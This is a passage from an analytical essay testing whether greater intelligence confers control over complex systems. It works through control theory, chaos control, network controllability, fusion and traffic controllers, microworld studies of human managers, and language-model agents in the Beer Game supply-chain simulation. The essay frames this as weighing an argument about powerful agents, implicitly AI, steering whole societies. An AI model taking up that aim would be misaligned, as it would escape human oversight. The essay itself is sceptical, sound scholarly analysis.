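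These rank tests apply to linear systems, and most complex systems are not linear. A nonlinear system can fail Kalman's test in its linear approximation and still be controllable. The review gives the example of a car, which cannot move sideways in the linear approximation around a standstill, though drivers park in tight spaces by combining steering with short movements forwards and backwards. *Controllability transition and nonlocality in network control* (2013) gives another example, with three variables. Liu and Barabási think a general theory for nonlinear systems may not be feasible, so nobody can use a test of this kind to settle whether an economy is controllable.

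### Holding a chaotic system in place

In 1990 Edward Ott, Celso Grebogi and James Yorke showed how to control a chaotic system with very small inputs. Such a system typically passes close to many orbits that would repeat forever if it landed on them exactly, but the orbits are unstable, so it soon drifts away. In their method, known as OGY, the controller waits until the system comes near a chosen orbit and then corrects it slightly on each cycle.

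The logistic map, a one-line model of a fluctuating animal population, shows how this works. If $x$ is this year's population as a fraction of some maximum, next year's is

$$x'=r\,x\,(1-x)$$

With $r=3.9$ the population fluctuates chaotically. It would stay constant at $x^*=1-1/r\approx0.744$, but the slope of the map there is $2-r=-1.9$, so a small deviation $d$ nearly doubles each year and switches sides. Suppose the controller can adjust $r$ a little, as a park manager might adjust the food supply. Raising $r$ by $\delta$ for one year adds about $x^*(1-x^*)\,\delta\approx0.191\,\delta$ to the next value, and therefore

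$$d'\approx-1.9\,d+0.191\,\delta$$

Setting $d'$ to zero gives $\delta\approx10\,d$. If the population is 0.005 too high, the controller raises $r$ by about 0.05, or 1.3 per cent, for one year. Without the correction, the next deviation would be about −0.0096. With it, the next deviation is about −0.0002 rather than zero, because the formula omits small second-order terms. A second correction brings the deviation to within 0.000001 of zero.

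Suppose the controller can measure the population only to within 0.0001. Near the fixed point, a forecast based on that measurement is nearly worthless after twelve years, when it is wrong by about 0.2. But the controller measures again each year, so its error stays at about 0.0002, and it can hold the population near 0.744 indefinitely.

The method works with small inputs because the system is sensitive. A push of size $p$ grows as any small difference does, reaching $p\,e^{\lambda t}$ after a time $t$, so producing a change of size $a$ at that time takes a push of only $a\,e^{-\lambda t}$. In a stable system, the push would not grow. But errors in the measured state grow at the same rate as the push, so controlling the system with one weak push requires knowing the state to within less than the size of that push. Frequent measurement relaxes this requirement, because each push then has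 to work for only one step.

A controller that can make only small corrections has to wait until the system comes close to the target state. *Persistence of Li-Yorke chaos in systems with relay* (2017) applies the same formula at $r=3.9$ and lets $r$ move by at most 0.08, so the correction works only when $x$ is within about 0.008 of the fixed point. The map in that simulation drove a pair of oscillators, and their motion became regular only about 70 time units after the control came on. It stayed regular for some time after the control went off, and then chaos returned. Tighter limits on the input lengthen the wait. In another example in Liu and Barabási's review, a controller that could change its parameter by less than 1 per cent had to wait 86 steps before it could act. *The Control of Dynamical Systems* describes a controller that held the logistic map, at $r=3.8$, on cycles of one,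 two, four, five and seven steps in turn, for 2,000 steps each, without ever changing $r$ by more than 0.1 per cent.

Experimenters have stabilised lasers, a magnetic ribbon and an oscillating chemical reaction in this way. They do not need the system's equations, because they can estimate the slope and the effect of the input from observation.

The method is seriously limited because small inputs can only select from the orbits the system already has. Holding the population at 0.6, for example, would require cutting $r$ by more than a third, to 2.5. It is also unclear how far the method extends to systems with many variables. Liu and Barabási cite work from 1992 that extends it to any number of variables, but Chen, Wang and colleagues (2015) write in *The paradox of controlling complex networks* that researchers can control chaos only in systems with few variables.

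### Enough responses, and the need for a model

Under Ashby's law of requisite variety, a controller also needs enough different responses. The table below illustrates this with four disturbances to a room's temperature and three responses. Each cell gives the remaining deviation from the target, in degrees.

| Disturbance | Heat (+2) | Do nothing (0) | Cool (−2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold night (−2) | 0 | −2 | −4 |
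| Ordinary day (0) | +2 | 0 | −2 |
| Room full of people (+2) | +4 | +2 | 0 |
| Heatwave (+4) | +6 | +4 | +2 |

Within each column, every disturbance leads to a different result. Each response can therefore cancel at most one disturbance exactly, and three responses can cancel at most three. The heatwave leaves the room at least two degrees too warm whatever the controller does. In general, if no response takes two disturbances to the same result, $D$ disturbances and $R$ responses leave at least $D/R$ different results.

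A more intelligent controller can choose the best cell in each row, but it cannot add a column just by thinking. It might invent a stronger air conditioner, but somebody would still have to build and install it. The variety a controller needs also depends on how precise the control has to be. If the people in the room accept any temperature within two degrees of the target, doing nothing is enough for three of the disturbances and cooling handles the heatwave, so two responses suffice. The number of responses must therefore grow with the number of disturbances that would otherwise push the chosen variable out of range, but the law does not imply that a government needs a separate response for every event in an economy.

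Roger Conant and Ashby went further in a 1970 paper whose title asserts that every good regulator of a system must be a model of it. If they were right, good control would require knowledge of the system, even if it did not require forecasts. Their regulator observes the system's state and picks a response. A good one minimises the entropy of the outcomes, which means making them as concentrated as possible. They proved that the simplest of the best regulators always give the same response to the same state. In the table, such a regulator follows the rule "heat on a cold night, do nothing on an ordinary day, otherwise cool". They call this fixed rule from states to responses a model.

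The original theorem proves less than its title suggests. *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (2025) points out that it covers only regulators without unnecessary complexity, which two bloggers had also noted earlier. A regulator could choose at random between two equally good responses, instead of following a fixed rule, and do just as well. The paper proposes a different theorem, in which a regulator has a model if an observer can consistently interpret its internal states as beliefs about the system. By this definition every good regulator has a model, but the model may be trivial. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) objects that the original theorem's premises are very unlikely to hold in real settings.

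Control engineers have a firmer result, the internal model principle, which *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) discusses alongside Conant and Ashby's theorem. Under this principle, a controller can perfectly cancel a whole class of disturbances only if it contains a copy of the process that generates them. That copy can be very small. A heating controller can cancel a constant draught just by keeping a running total of past errors, without a model of the weather or the building. None of these results implies that a controller must be able to forecast the system far ahead.

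### Steering a large network

The examples so far have few variables. McKenzie (2025), in *Emergence*, describes climate change, epidemics and economic instability as problems of large systems whose collective properties are often "resistant to control". Liu, Slotine and Barabási (2011), in *Controllability of complex networks*, proposed a way to measure that resistance. They treated a system as a network of variables and counted the driver nodes, which are the variables that need their own input for the whole network to pass Kalman's test.

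To find the drivers, one draws an arrow from each variable to every variable it acts on, then selects as many arrows as possible without letting any two share a starting point or an end point. Every variable that no selected arrow points to is a driver and needs its own input. In a chain, where each variable acts only on the next, one input at the top is enough. If one variable acts on three others, three of the four need inputs, because the first cannot set the others independently. The method requires only a map of which variables act on which, because a network that can be controlled at one set of link strengths can be controlled with the same inputs at almost any other.

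In networks of genes that regulate one another, about 80 per cent of the nodes had to be drivers. Several social networks needed far fewer. One driver was enough in a network of 77 people at a manufacturing company, and 20 per cent of the nodes were enough in a network of about 36,600 mobile phone users. Other networks of people needed a much larger share, such as 67 per cent for voting among Wikipedia editors. Drivers tended not to be the best-connected nodes.

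The figures are based on linear dynamics and are sensitive to how the nodes behave when left alone, so they don't show that one employee could run the company. Liu and Barabási explain that if every node also acts on itself, with a strength independent of all the others, a single input satisfies the test for a network of any size. If the strengths are all equal, the original count still holds.

A more damaging objection is that the calculated signals often leave a network far from the chosen state. Chen and colleagues tested such signals on simulated networks of 100 nodes, giving inputs to the minimum set of drivers. In the networks that needed the fewest drivers, the chance of success was close to zero when nodes had on average six or eight links. The signals fail because long chains of influence magnify errors. The magnification grows exponentially with the length of the chain and exceeds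 a trillion in chains of more than seven nodes. Ordinary computer arithmetic keeps about sixteen digits, so a magnification of a trillion leaves only about four accurate. More precise arithmetic fixed only a few of the failed cases.

The energy required grows in a similar way. Energy here means the sum of the squared inputs over time, a general measure of effort. Liu and Barabási report that the energy needed to move a network of $N$ nodes and $N_D$ drivers in its most difficult direction grows roughly as $e^{N/N_D}$. For 100 nodes, that factor is about $10^{43}$ with one driver, 22,000 with ten, and 7 with fifty. *Controlling complex networks* (2012) derives energy bounds that behave differently for short and long control times. Taking more time saves energy at first, but in some directions the savings eventually stop.

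More intelligence would not reduce these amounts of energy, because they already assume the best possible input. More points of access or a less ambitious goal would. *Energy Scaling of Targeted Optimal Control of Complex Networks* (2016) found that the energy falls exponentially as the controller sets fewer of the variables, and argues that controlling all of them is usually unnecessary. The calculations also apply to signals planned in advance. Liu and Barabási note that engineers rarely use such signals, which are very sensitive to noise, and prefer feedback. The objection is therefore strong against an agent that wants to put every part of a society into a chosen state, but much weaker against one that wants to keep a few averages within a range.

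### Plasma and traffic

Nuclear fusion is a demanding physical test of feedback control. A tokamak is a ring-shaped vessel in which magnetic coils hold a plasma, a gas so hot that electrons have separated from their nuclei. The plasma is turbulent, and the tall shapes that physicists prefer are unstable, so without correction the plasma drifts into the wall within a fraction of a second.

In 2022 Jonas Degrave and colleagues, from Google DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center, reported that a neural network had controlled the plasma in a Swiss tokamak. The network had learned in a simulator by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with rewards for coming close to the target. It read the magnetic sensors and set the voltages of 19 coils 10,000 times a second, and it held the edge of the plasma within about a centimetre of the desired shape. It also briefly kept two separate plasmas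 in the vessel at once. It controlled the plasma's current, position and outline without predicting the turbulence inside.

Later work has extended this to other machines. Conventional controllers first reconstruct the plasma's shape from sensor readings and then apply a linear approximation. *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* (2025) reports a network that saves time by skipping the reconstruction. On DIII-D, a mid-size American tokamak, the network reached its targets in the first experiment without further tuning and kept control through sudden changes in the plasma. It depended heavily on a good simulator, but only during training.

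*Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Fusion Scenario Development* (2026) lists further work from 2026, including a controller for the Chinese tokamak EAST that handles large transient disturbances and another that works with arbitrary subsets of the sensors. *Real-time virtual circuits for plasma shape control via neural network emulators* (2026) describes an alternative to reinforcement learning. In an experiment on the British tokamak MAST Upgrade, neural networks calculated, during operation, the combinations of coil currents that adjust the plasma's shape.

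Some plasma problems have to be predicted, but only a fraction of a second ahead. A tearing instability breaks up the magnetic surfaces that confine the plasma, and once it has begun it may be too late to act. Jaemin Seo and colleagues reported in 2024 that a controller on DIII-D had avoided such instabilities by estimating their likelihood up to 300 milliseconds ahead and adjusting the plasma's heating and shape.

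Traffic is closer to the systems in dispute, because its parts are people. On a busy road, a driver who brakes slightly makes the next driver brake a little later and a little harder, and after enough cars the traffic stops. In a 2018 study, Raphael Stern and colleagues reproduced this with a little over twenty cars on a circular track in Arizona, where stop-and-go waves formed with no obstacle on the road. They then had a computer keep one car close to the average speed of the traffic, with a gap in front that absorbed the waves. The waves died down, hard braking became much rarer, and fuel use fell by up to about 40 per cent.

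The computer did not need to forecast what any driver would do. By controlling fewer than 5 per cent of the cars, it controlled the size of the waves across the whole group. It had no influence on how many people wanted to drive, and on a circular track nobody could change lanes to fill the gap. In November 2022 a larger team took 100 automated cars onto a motorway near Nashville, where effects are harder to measure because traffic varies so much from day to day.

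### Sensors, actuators, energy and speed

In all these cases the controller had fast measurements of the right variables, and devices strong enough to correct them. Like a thermostat, it needed no general intelligence. Even a brilliant physicist could not control the tokamak's plasma by hand, because no person can adjust 19 coils 10,000 times a second. An intelligent agent might design better sensors and control devices, but it would still need materials, permission and time to build them.

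Information about complex systems is often missing too. Liu and Barabási write that a controller usually needs a map of which parts interact, a description of how they interact, and the numerical values in that description. When they wrote, the available maps for human cells covered less than a fifth of the potential interactions between proteins. They add that many control problems can be solved without a full description of the system, as the OGY method shows.

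Small disturbances can have large effects on the atmosphere, but the weather is hard to steer because there are very few places to intervene. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US government's Project Stormfury tried to weaken hurricanes by dropping silver iodide into them from aircraft. Crews seeded four hurricanes on eight days, and on four of those days the winds fell by between 10 and 30 per cent. Researchers later found that hurricane clouds contain too little of the supercooled water that the seeding was supposed to freeze, which made it a poor way to act on the storms. They also found that hurricanes often weaken in the same way without seeding, so nobody could tell its effect from natural variation.

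A more recent idea is to use chaos deliberately. According to *Guided Diffusion Sampling for Precipitation Forecast Interventions* (2026), the meteorologist Ross Hoffman suggested that small changes to the atmosphere might alter how the weather develops. *Regime identification and control of extremes in the non-autonomous Lorenz model* (2025) tried this in a very simple model of the atmosphere and found that well-timed pushes with minimal energy substantially changed the model's behaviour. The paper calls this approach "Weather Jiu-Jitsu" and acknowledges that the model omits the physical means of delivering a push, such as cloud seeding or heating the air with lasers.

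The leverage may also be smaller than the phrase "butterfly effect" suggests. If large-scale differences double every three days, as Lorenz estimated, a push at that scale grows only about 25-fold in two weeks. A smaller push grows faster at first, but so do small errors in the observations, and a controller that cannot measure those errors cannot predict the effect of its push.

Many earlier simulations of storm control in effect gave the controller knowledge of the future. *Data-driven Exploration of Tropical Cyclone's Controllability* (2025) explains that they compared a simulated storm with a second run of the same model that included the intervention, and treated the first run as the truth even beyond the period over which anyone could have predicted it. In the paper's fairer test, one simulation stands in for the real storm, and the controller uses a set of forecasts to choose its interventions,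 as it would have to in practice. The paper presents the first use of its forecast-based control method on a simulated tropical cyclone. The test is more realistic about what the controller knows, but controlling a real storm would still require machinery to carry out the interventions over the open sea before the forecasts went out of date. Japan's Moonshot programme is exploring ways to reduce the intensity of heavy rainfall by 2050, a much more modest goal than choosing where the rain falls.

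## How well intelligent people and AI agents run simulated systems

The controllers that balance sticks, hold plasmas and smooth traffic work because engineers decided beforehand what to measure and adjust. The manager of a town or company has to work out much of this while the system is running. The second premise of the argument for control is that greater capability improves performance at such tasks. Psychologists have tested this since the 1970s by having people run simulated towns and factories and comparing their performance with their intelligence test scores. More recently, researchers have put AI agents in charge of a simulated supply chain.

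### Bounded rationality

Herbert Simon objected that no real person can make decisions the way economists of the 1950s usually described, by knowing every option, working out what each would lead to and picking the best. In his account of bounded rationality, people with limited time and information set a standard for what is good enough and take the first option that meets it, which he called satisficing. Someone selling a house, for example, can't compare every offer they might get, so they set a price and accept the first offer above it. If nobody offers that much, they lower the price.

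Even a small simulated company has far too many options to compare. Süß and Kretzschmar (2018), in *Impact of Cognitive Abilities and Prior Knowledge on Complex Problem Solving Performance*, describe the Tailorshop, a simulated shirt factory in which the player sets ten variables each month for a year, such as the number of workers and the advertising budget. If each variable had only three settings, there would be $3^{10}=59{,}049$ possible decisions in the first month and $3^{120}$, or about $10^{57}$, possible plans for the year, too many for any computer to try. Any player can consider only a tiny fraction of these plans, and a more intelligent player may be better at choosing which to consider. But greater computing power doesn't supply facts that the simulation hides.

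### Tanaland and Lohhausen

The German psychologist Dietrich Dörner suspected that human thinking was badly suited to complex systems. Dörner (1983), in *Denken und Handeln in Unbestimmtheit und Komplexität* ("Thinking and acting under uncertainty and complexity"), described an extinct giant deer whose three-metre antlers were a powerful weapon until they began to catch in the brambles. He asked whether people had used their intelligence to build a world now too tangled for them. He said that people have admirable long-term memory but can process only a little new information at a time, and a complex, fast-changing system produces a lot of it.

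Politicians are hard to study because they dislike having psychologists watch them at work and their biographies are often unreliable. Dörner noticed that ordinary citizens who wrote to newspapers were sure they could govern better, so he built microworlds, computer simulations of complex systems, for test subjects to run.

One simulation gave the player dictatorial powers over Tanaland, a simulated African community, and instructions to improve the people's well-being. According to *The Logic of Failure* (2011), a blog post about Dörner's book of that name, players could change their policies in six sessions over ten simulated years. They introduced artificial fertiliser and better medical care, after which more children were born and fewer people died. Everything went well for the first three sessions, but famine typically broke out in the 88th month.

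The food supply grew by roughly a fixed amount each year, while the population grew by a fixed percentage. In an example with invented figures, there is food for 1,300 people at the start, and the supply grows by enough for another 200 each year. The population starts at 1,000 and grows by 15 per cent a year. The surplus rises from food for 300 people to food for 379 after three years, so the policy seems to be working. After six years the surplus is down to 187, and the food runs short early in the eighth year. By the time the surplus is visibly shrinking, the extra children have already been born, so feedback about the food supply comes too late and a player has to look several years ahead.

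Lohhausen, a simulated small town in central Europe, was more complicated. Wenke and Frensch (2003) describe the task in *Is Success or Failure at Solving Complex Problems Related to Intellectual Ability?* Each player became mayor, with absolute power over the town's resources, and the only goal was to make the town prosper. Players could raise taxes, build schools, hire workers for the local factory or close businesses. Dörner's team told them about many problems, from youth unemployment to a swimming pool that needed new tiles, and players could ask for any other information. The team taped their questions and reasoning and entered their decisions into the computer, which calculated how the town would respond.

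The goal "prosper" is vague, and successful players began by working out exactly what they wanted. Unsuccessful players took up whichever complaint was most conspicuous and dropped it when a more conspicuous one appeared. Some of them wandered from topic to topic, while others got lost in details. Successful players made more decisions and supported each main measure with several smaller ones. As the game went on, they asked fewer but more detailed questions than the others, and they stopped more often to examine their own thinking.

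Some players in Dörner's simulations reacted to failure with aggression. They dismissed workers en masse when factory production fell, or threatened to execute workers for sabotage. Others developed headaches, overslept and missed their appointments, or tried to discuss the purpose of the experiment instead of the simulated town's problems.

Dörner drew these contrasts by comparing the best players with the worst. This shows the range of behaviour but not which habits caused the failures. A mayor whose town is failing faces more emergencies than one whose town is thriving, and may jump between them for that reason.

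Dörner's most disputed finding was that intelligence did not explain who succeeded. He said that neither education nor training in the sciences rather than the humanities explained it either. Wenke and Frensch report his conclusion that success in governing the town was unrelated to IQ but seemed to go with extroversion and self-confidence. Funke (1995), in *Experimental Research on Complex Problem Solving*, recalls that Dörner's team trained some players in general strategy and others in tactics. These players considered the sessions helpful, but they governed no better than players who had had none.

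### The later correction

*Complex problem solving and intelligence* (Stadler, Becker and colleagues, 2015) combined 47 studies with 13,740 participants and found an average correlation of 0.43 between intelligence and success at running simulated systems. This contradicts Dörner's earlier claim that intelligence does not predict such success. Running simulated systems is the most direct test of whether intelligence gives control, so his claim, if correct, would have been strong evidence that it doesn't.

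A correlation of 0 would mean that intelligence test scores gave no indication of who would do well, and 1 would mean that they predicted the results exactly. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variation in results that goes along with variation in intelligence, which here is about 18 per cent. If two people picked at random both ran the system, the more intelligent one would do better about 64 times out of 100, assuming that test scores and results both follow a bell curve.

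The correlation between intelligence and performance depends heavily on the kind of simulation. Süß and Kretzschmar report that in Stadler's analysis it was 0.58 for minimal systems and 0.34 for lifelike ones such as the Tailorshop. A minimal system has at most three inputs and three outputs, usually with made-up names, and takes less than five minutes. The player can work it out completely by changing one input at a time and watching the effect. This strategy is not enough in a system with many variables, delayed effects and changes the player didn't cause.

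Psychologists disagree about whether minimal systems measure the ability to handle complexity. In *When Less Is Less*, Funke, Fischer and Holt (2017) reply to researchers who had called minimal systems the better test. They accept that these systems are useful for studying particular aspects of problem-solving but see limited value in them as a measure of the whole ability. The lower figure is more relevant to the dispute about control, because a lifelike microworld is closer to an economy than a minimal system is. Intelligence may therefore become less useful as systems become more complex.

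Unreliable scores are another possible explanation for the lower figure. If a player who does well today often does badly next month, the score contains a lot of chance, and chance weakens any correlation. In the standard formula

$$r_{\text{observed}}=r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{R_1R_2}$$

$R_1$ and $R_2$ are the reliabilities of the two scores, where 1 means chance has no effect on the score. Suppose the intelligence test has a reliability of 0.9, the microworld has a reliability of 0.5, and the true correlation is 0.5. The observed correlation will then be about 0.34, which happens to be the figure for lifelike systems.

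These values are realistic. Danner, Hagemann and colleagues (2011), in *Beyond IQ*, cite studies in which people played the same microworld several times, and the correlation between successive results was only 0.37 to 0.62. Many of the early experiments measured success from a single game. Unreliability of this kind can hide a relation with intelligence but can't create one, so it counts against Dörner's zero more than against the later figure. (Funke adds that players learn from their first attempt, so a changed result isn't always due to chance.)

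Danner and colleagues tried to separate lasting ability from good and bad days. They tested 173 employees of various companies and retested 151 of them several months later. Each time, participants took two intelligence tests, ran the Tailorshop and steered a simulated spacecraft. Their lasting ability to run the simulations was substantially related to general intelligence. It also helped predict how supervisors rated their work, even after accounting for intelligence.

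Researchers were slow to agree on a correction. In *Complex problem solving and intelligence*, Wenke, Frensch and Funke (2005) still saw little if any evidence that complex problem solving was related to overall intelligence, although they thought particular components, such as processing capacity, might matter. Süß and Kretzschmar also argue that reasoning is the component to measure, because a broad intelligence score includes abilities that are of little use to a factory manager, such as memorising lists.

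### Knowledge of the particular system

Süß and Kretzschmar ran two studies of their own on how intelligence helps. In 1990, for the first study, they gave 137 Berlin high-school students a long intelligence test and tests of general economics and knowledge of the Tailorshop. The students then ran two versions of the Tailorshop for twelve simulated months each. Each student's score combined the company's total assets at the end of both runs, to make it more reliable.

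The correlation with success was 0.22 for the broad intelligence score, 0.34 for reasoning, and 0.51 for knowledge of the Tailorshop before the students took charge. Once the analysis took knowledge into account, reasoning had no significant direct effect. Students who reasoned well ran the factory better mainly because they understood it better beforehand. They may have learned more economics over the years, or been better at turning general economics into correct guesses about this factory.

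In the second study, 152 university students managed a simulated forestry company with 85 variables for 50 simulated months. The designers gave the trees, pests and fertilisers invented names so that knowledge of real forestry would be of little use, and such knowledge had no significant correlation with success. Reasoning correlated with success at 0.34, the same as in the shirt factory. Knowledge of the simulated forest again correlated more strongly, at 0.51, but the researchers measured it only after the students had finished, so the students may have gained some of it by succeeding.

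In both studies, numerical reasoning predicted success slightly better than reasoning as a whole. After correction for the unreliability of the reasoning test, numerical reasoning correlated with success at 0.43 in the factory and 0.46 in the forest. Both correlations are below the 0.58 for minimal systems, but they are not corrected for chance variation in the microworld results.

Success in one system also only weakly predicts success in another. When Werner Wittmann's group had the same people run a power plant, the Tailorshop and a high-technology company, the correlations between their results were only 0.22 to 0.38. Reasoning and general intelligence accounted for almost all that the three results had in common. General ability therefore gives a modest advantage in many systems, but much of the remaining difference in performance depends on the particular system. These results suggest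 that even a superintelligence would have to learn each new system, though it might do so very quickly.

All these studies compare people with one another, so they don't show how well anybody did in absolute terms. If every player causes a famine in Tanaland, the more intelligent ones may only cause it later. The participants were mostly students, whose abilities cover a narrow range, and nobody can extrapolate from their results to a mind far more intelligent than any human.

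Some failures may even be peculiar to people. *Human error in complex problem solving and dynamic decision making* (Dörner and Güss, 2022) describes 24 errors observed in three microworlds, such as sticking to a previously successful routine after conditions have changed. Earlier explanations relied mainly on missing knowledge and bounded rationality. Dörner and Güss attribute such errors to how emotions and motives interact with thinking, so a machine might avoid some of them. But they did not count how often each error occurred, so their list can't show how much of the damage comes from emotion.

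### The Beer Game

The Beer Game, a classroom simulation from the 1960s, is much simpler than Lohhausen, and AI agents have now played it under the same conditions as people. Four players form a supply chain made up of a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each week, the factory decides how many cases of beer to brew, and each of the other players decides how many to order from the next stage up. Storing unsold beer costs money, and so does every week that an order goes unfilled. The team tries to keep the chain's total cost low. The players may not talk to one another, only the retailer sees what customers buy, and a shipment typically takes two weeks to arrive.

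In the standard version, customers buy four cases a week for four weeks and eight cases a week from then on. A simplified example shows why this change causes trouble. A retailer wants to keep 12 cases on the shelf. At the end of each week, the retailer orders as many cases as customers bought that week, plus any shortfall from 12. The wholesaler always delivers in full, and each order arrives two weeks after the retailer places it.

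| Week | Delivered | Sold | Left on the shelf | Ordered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 12 | 4 |
| 5 | 4 | 8 | 8 | 12 |
| 6 | 4 | 8 | 4 | 16 |
| 7 | 12 | 8 | 8 | 12 |
| 8 | 16 | 8 | 16 | 4 |
| 9 | 12 | 8 | 20 | 0 |
| 10 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 4 |

In week 6 the shelf is eight cases short, and the retailer orders eight to make up the shortage even though four are already on the way. In weeks 5 to 7 the retailer orders 16 cases more than customers buy, twice as many as the shelf needs. The shelf then overflows, the retailer stops ordering, and by week 12 the shelf is down to four cases again. With these rules the cycle repeats every six weeks forever, even though customers buy eight cases every week.

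A retailer who counts the beer already on order avoids this. In week 4, the retailer has 12 cases on the shelf and eight on order, 20 in all, and can keep this total at 20 by ordering each week what customers have just bought. The shelf falls to eight cases in week 5 and four in week 6, then stays at four because eight cases now arrive every week. Ordering eight extra cases once would bring the shelf back up to 12.

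The swings grow as they move up the chain. Let all four players follow the first retailer's rule, and suppose for simplicity that each learns of the order from the stage below in the same week. In week 5 each player receives four cases as usual. If the stage below wants $n$ cases, the player has $16-n$ left and orders

$$n+12-(16-n)=2n-4$$

A negative amount left means that the player owes beer. Customers want eight cases, so the retailer orders 12, the wholesaler 20 and the distributor 36, and the factory brews 68. The increase over the usual four cases doubles at every stage. This growth of order swings from customer to factory is the bullwhip effect. (In the real game orders take time to travel, so the swing reaches the factory some weeks later.)

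People make the first retailer's mistake. In *Modeling Managerial Behavior*, Sterman (1987) analysed how players order in a version of the game and found that they largely neglect goods they have ordered but not yet received. He called such errors misperceptions of feedback. Adding the beer on order to the beer on the shelf doesn't take unusual intelligence, so the game is a good example of a system that people control badly even though a simple rule would do much better.

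### AI agents in the Beer Game

In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) replaced the four players with AI agents. Each role was played by a language model, a program that generates text. The team compared the agents' results with those of more than 100 students from 12 classes at Georgia Tech, who had played under the same conditions. In the best arrangement, the agents' costs were 80 per cent lower than the students' on average. The team cites earlier research in which experienced managers played about as well as students, which suggests that students are not an especially easy benchmark.

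The improvement is recent. Earlier models that played without help did far worse than people. Long and colleagues give conflicting figures for these models' costs, roughly double the students' in one passage and about ten times the students' in another. Two models, Phi-4 and DeepSeek-R1, broke basic ordering rules in more than a quarter of cases. Replacing OpenAI's GPT-4o mini with the newer GPT-5 mini reduced costs by 70 per cent.

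The best results came from Qwen-3 4B, a small Chinese model with about four billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Llama 3.3, with 70 billion, had costs more than ten times as high by the team's figures, so a model's size does not show how well it will do this task. Long and colleagues attribute the difference to reasoning, since the newer models work through intermediate steps before they answer. That is plausible, but the experiment did not vary reasoning alone, and the models also differed in their training data and much else. General capability does not explain the ranking either, since GPT-5 mini does better than Qwen-3 4B on most general tests but had costs more than twice as high here.

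Information sometimes made up for a weaker model. The team added a central agent that could see the whole chain and gave the players selected facts but made no decisions. When it passed on what customers had bought that week, every model's costs fell, by 7 to 38 per cent. When it added five weeks of history and an analysis of how much demand varied, GPT-4o mini's costs fell by 69 per cent, but the more advanced models did worse than with that week's figure alone. With suitable information, the older models reached costs 32 per cent below the students'. Sharing stock levels and goods in transit, which usually helps people, helped the agents little and often made the bullwhip effect worse.

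### The agent bullwhip

Averages don't show how much the agents' results varied. Long and colleagues ran each arrangement 30 times with the same instructions and customer demand. The table gives the average cost over 25 weeks, the cost of the worst run, and the standard deviation as a percentage of the average. The last row shows Qwen-3 4B after further training.

| Long and colleagues' agents | Average cost | Worst run | Variation |
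|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 8,644 | 45% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4,026 | 8,912 | 52% |
| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 2,847 | 26% |
| Qwen-3 4B after training | 952 | 1,353 | 13% |

A company that relied on GPT-5 mini would occasionally pay more than twice the average for no external reason. Long and colleagues use the term "agent bullwhip" for differences between repeated games, whereas the ordinary bullwhip effect refers to swings within one game. In a given week, the retailer's order was almost the same in every run, but the wholesaler's varied more, and the distributor's and the factory's varied most. The differences also grew from week to week, because a slightly larger early order changes the stock that later decisions depend on.

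To separate the agents' contribution from the customers', the team split the variance of an order $q$ into two parts, where $D$ is the sequence of customer purchases:

$$\operatorname{Var}(q)=\operatorname{Var}_D\big(\mathbb E[q\mid D]\big)+\mathbb E_D\big[\operatorname{Var}(q\mid D)\big]$$

The first term measures how much the average order changes when demand changes. The second measures how much orders vary when demand is the same. The team then held demand at four cases a week, which made the first term zero. Orders still varied widely from run to run, especially at the stages closer to the factory, and all of that variation came from the agents.

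Language models choose their words partly at random. To reduce the effect of this, Long and colleagues asked the same question many times for every order and used the most common answer. The runs differed about as much as before, whether they took 10 answers or 100. The researchers conclude that random wording is not the main problem. The models lack a stable rule for managing stock, and if all the answers are overreactions to a shortage, the most common one will be too.

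That explains the high costs better than the differences between runs, since a bad rule applied consistently would give the same bad result every time. The differences could have two other causes. If a model is almost evenly split between ordering 12 cases and 16, even a vote of 100 can produce either order. Any remaining difference then grows along the chain. With the rule in the example above, one extra case ordered by the retailer becomes two ordered by the wholesaler, four by the distributor and eight at the factory.

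Training worked much better. The team used reinforcement learning on Qwen-3 4B, which played many games with randomly varying demand and became more likely to repeat decisions that led to lower costs. All four players used the same model, so it learned from every stage, though each agent saw only its own stage during play. Average cost fell by 40 per cent and the variation halved, even though the training had never included the game's standard pattern of demand. Using a language model therefore does not have to produce such inconsistency, at least in this game.

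Training four separate models, each on the costs of its own stage, made the supply chain perform worse than it did with no training, even though each agent improved by its own standard. Long and colleagues attribute this to a lack of information about the whole chain's costs. But their successful version also judged each order by the later costs of the stage that placed it, so pooling the experience of all four stages may have mattered more than how they measured cost.

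A simple spending limit also helped, without any training. An agent could spend no more in total than twice the customers' total demand, which stopped it from placing enormous orders when it ran short. For Qwen-3 4B, the variation fell from 26 to 12 per cent and the cost of the worst run fell by 45 per cent. The average cost fell by 22 per cent in this test, though elsewhere in the paper the team reports a saving of only 3 per cent from a budget limit. The limit improved control by removing options, which is compatible with requisite variety because a chain that serves eight cases a week has no use for orders of several hundred.

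Setting the limit required knowing how much customers would buy, and Long and colleagues acknowledge that this is harder when demand is uncertain. The limit must be low enough to have an effect but high enough for the agents to respond to a real increase in demand.

### What fixed rules leave out

In all these simulations the rules stay the same while the player learns them. Lohhausen's designers could have written down exactly how the town would respond to any tax, which nobody can do for a real town. AI agents benefit especially from fixed rules, because they can train on thousands of games in which the same actions have the same kinds of effects. A government has one economy and can't restart it after a mistake.

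The players also have unusual power, since the ruler of Tanaland and the mayor of Lohhausen can act without persuading anyone. Süß and Kretzschmar point out that real executives spend more than 80 per cent of their time talking with people, which the Tailorshop does not require. Experimenters also usually set the goal, because they cannot compare players who pursue different aims. In a real town, people disagree about what prosperity means, and a mayor who reaches one goal may lose another.

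The customers in the Beer Game want eight cases a week whatever the companies do, but real buyers respond to what suppliers do. If they expect a shortage, they may order more than they need in the hope of receiving enough. If a supplier cuts its prices for a month, they may stock up and then buy nothing the next month. A supplier that studies last year's orders to manage demand is therefore partly studying the effects of its own decisions.

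## Systems whose parts react to the controller

Unlike the weather, people respond to what they expect a controller to do as well as to what it does. A shopper who expects a sale next week may buy nothing this week, even though the shop has not yet changed any prices.

If $x$ is the state of the weather and $a$ is what a controller does to it, the next state is $x'=f(x,a)$, and experience gradually reveals $f$. For an economy the equation is

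$$x'=f(x,a,e)$$

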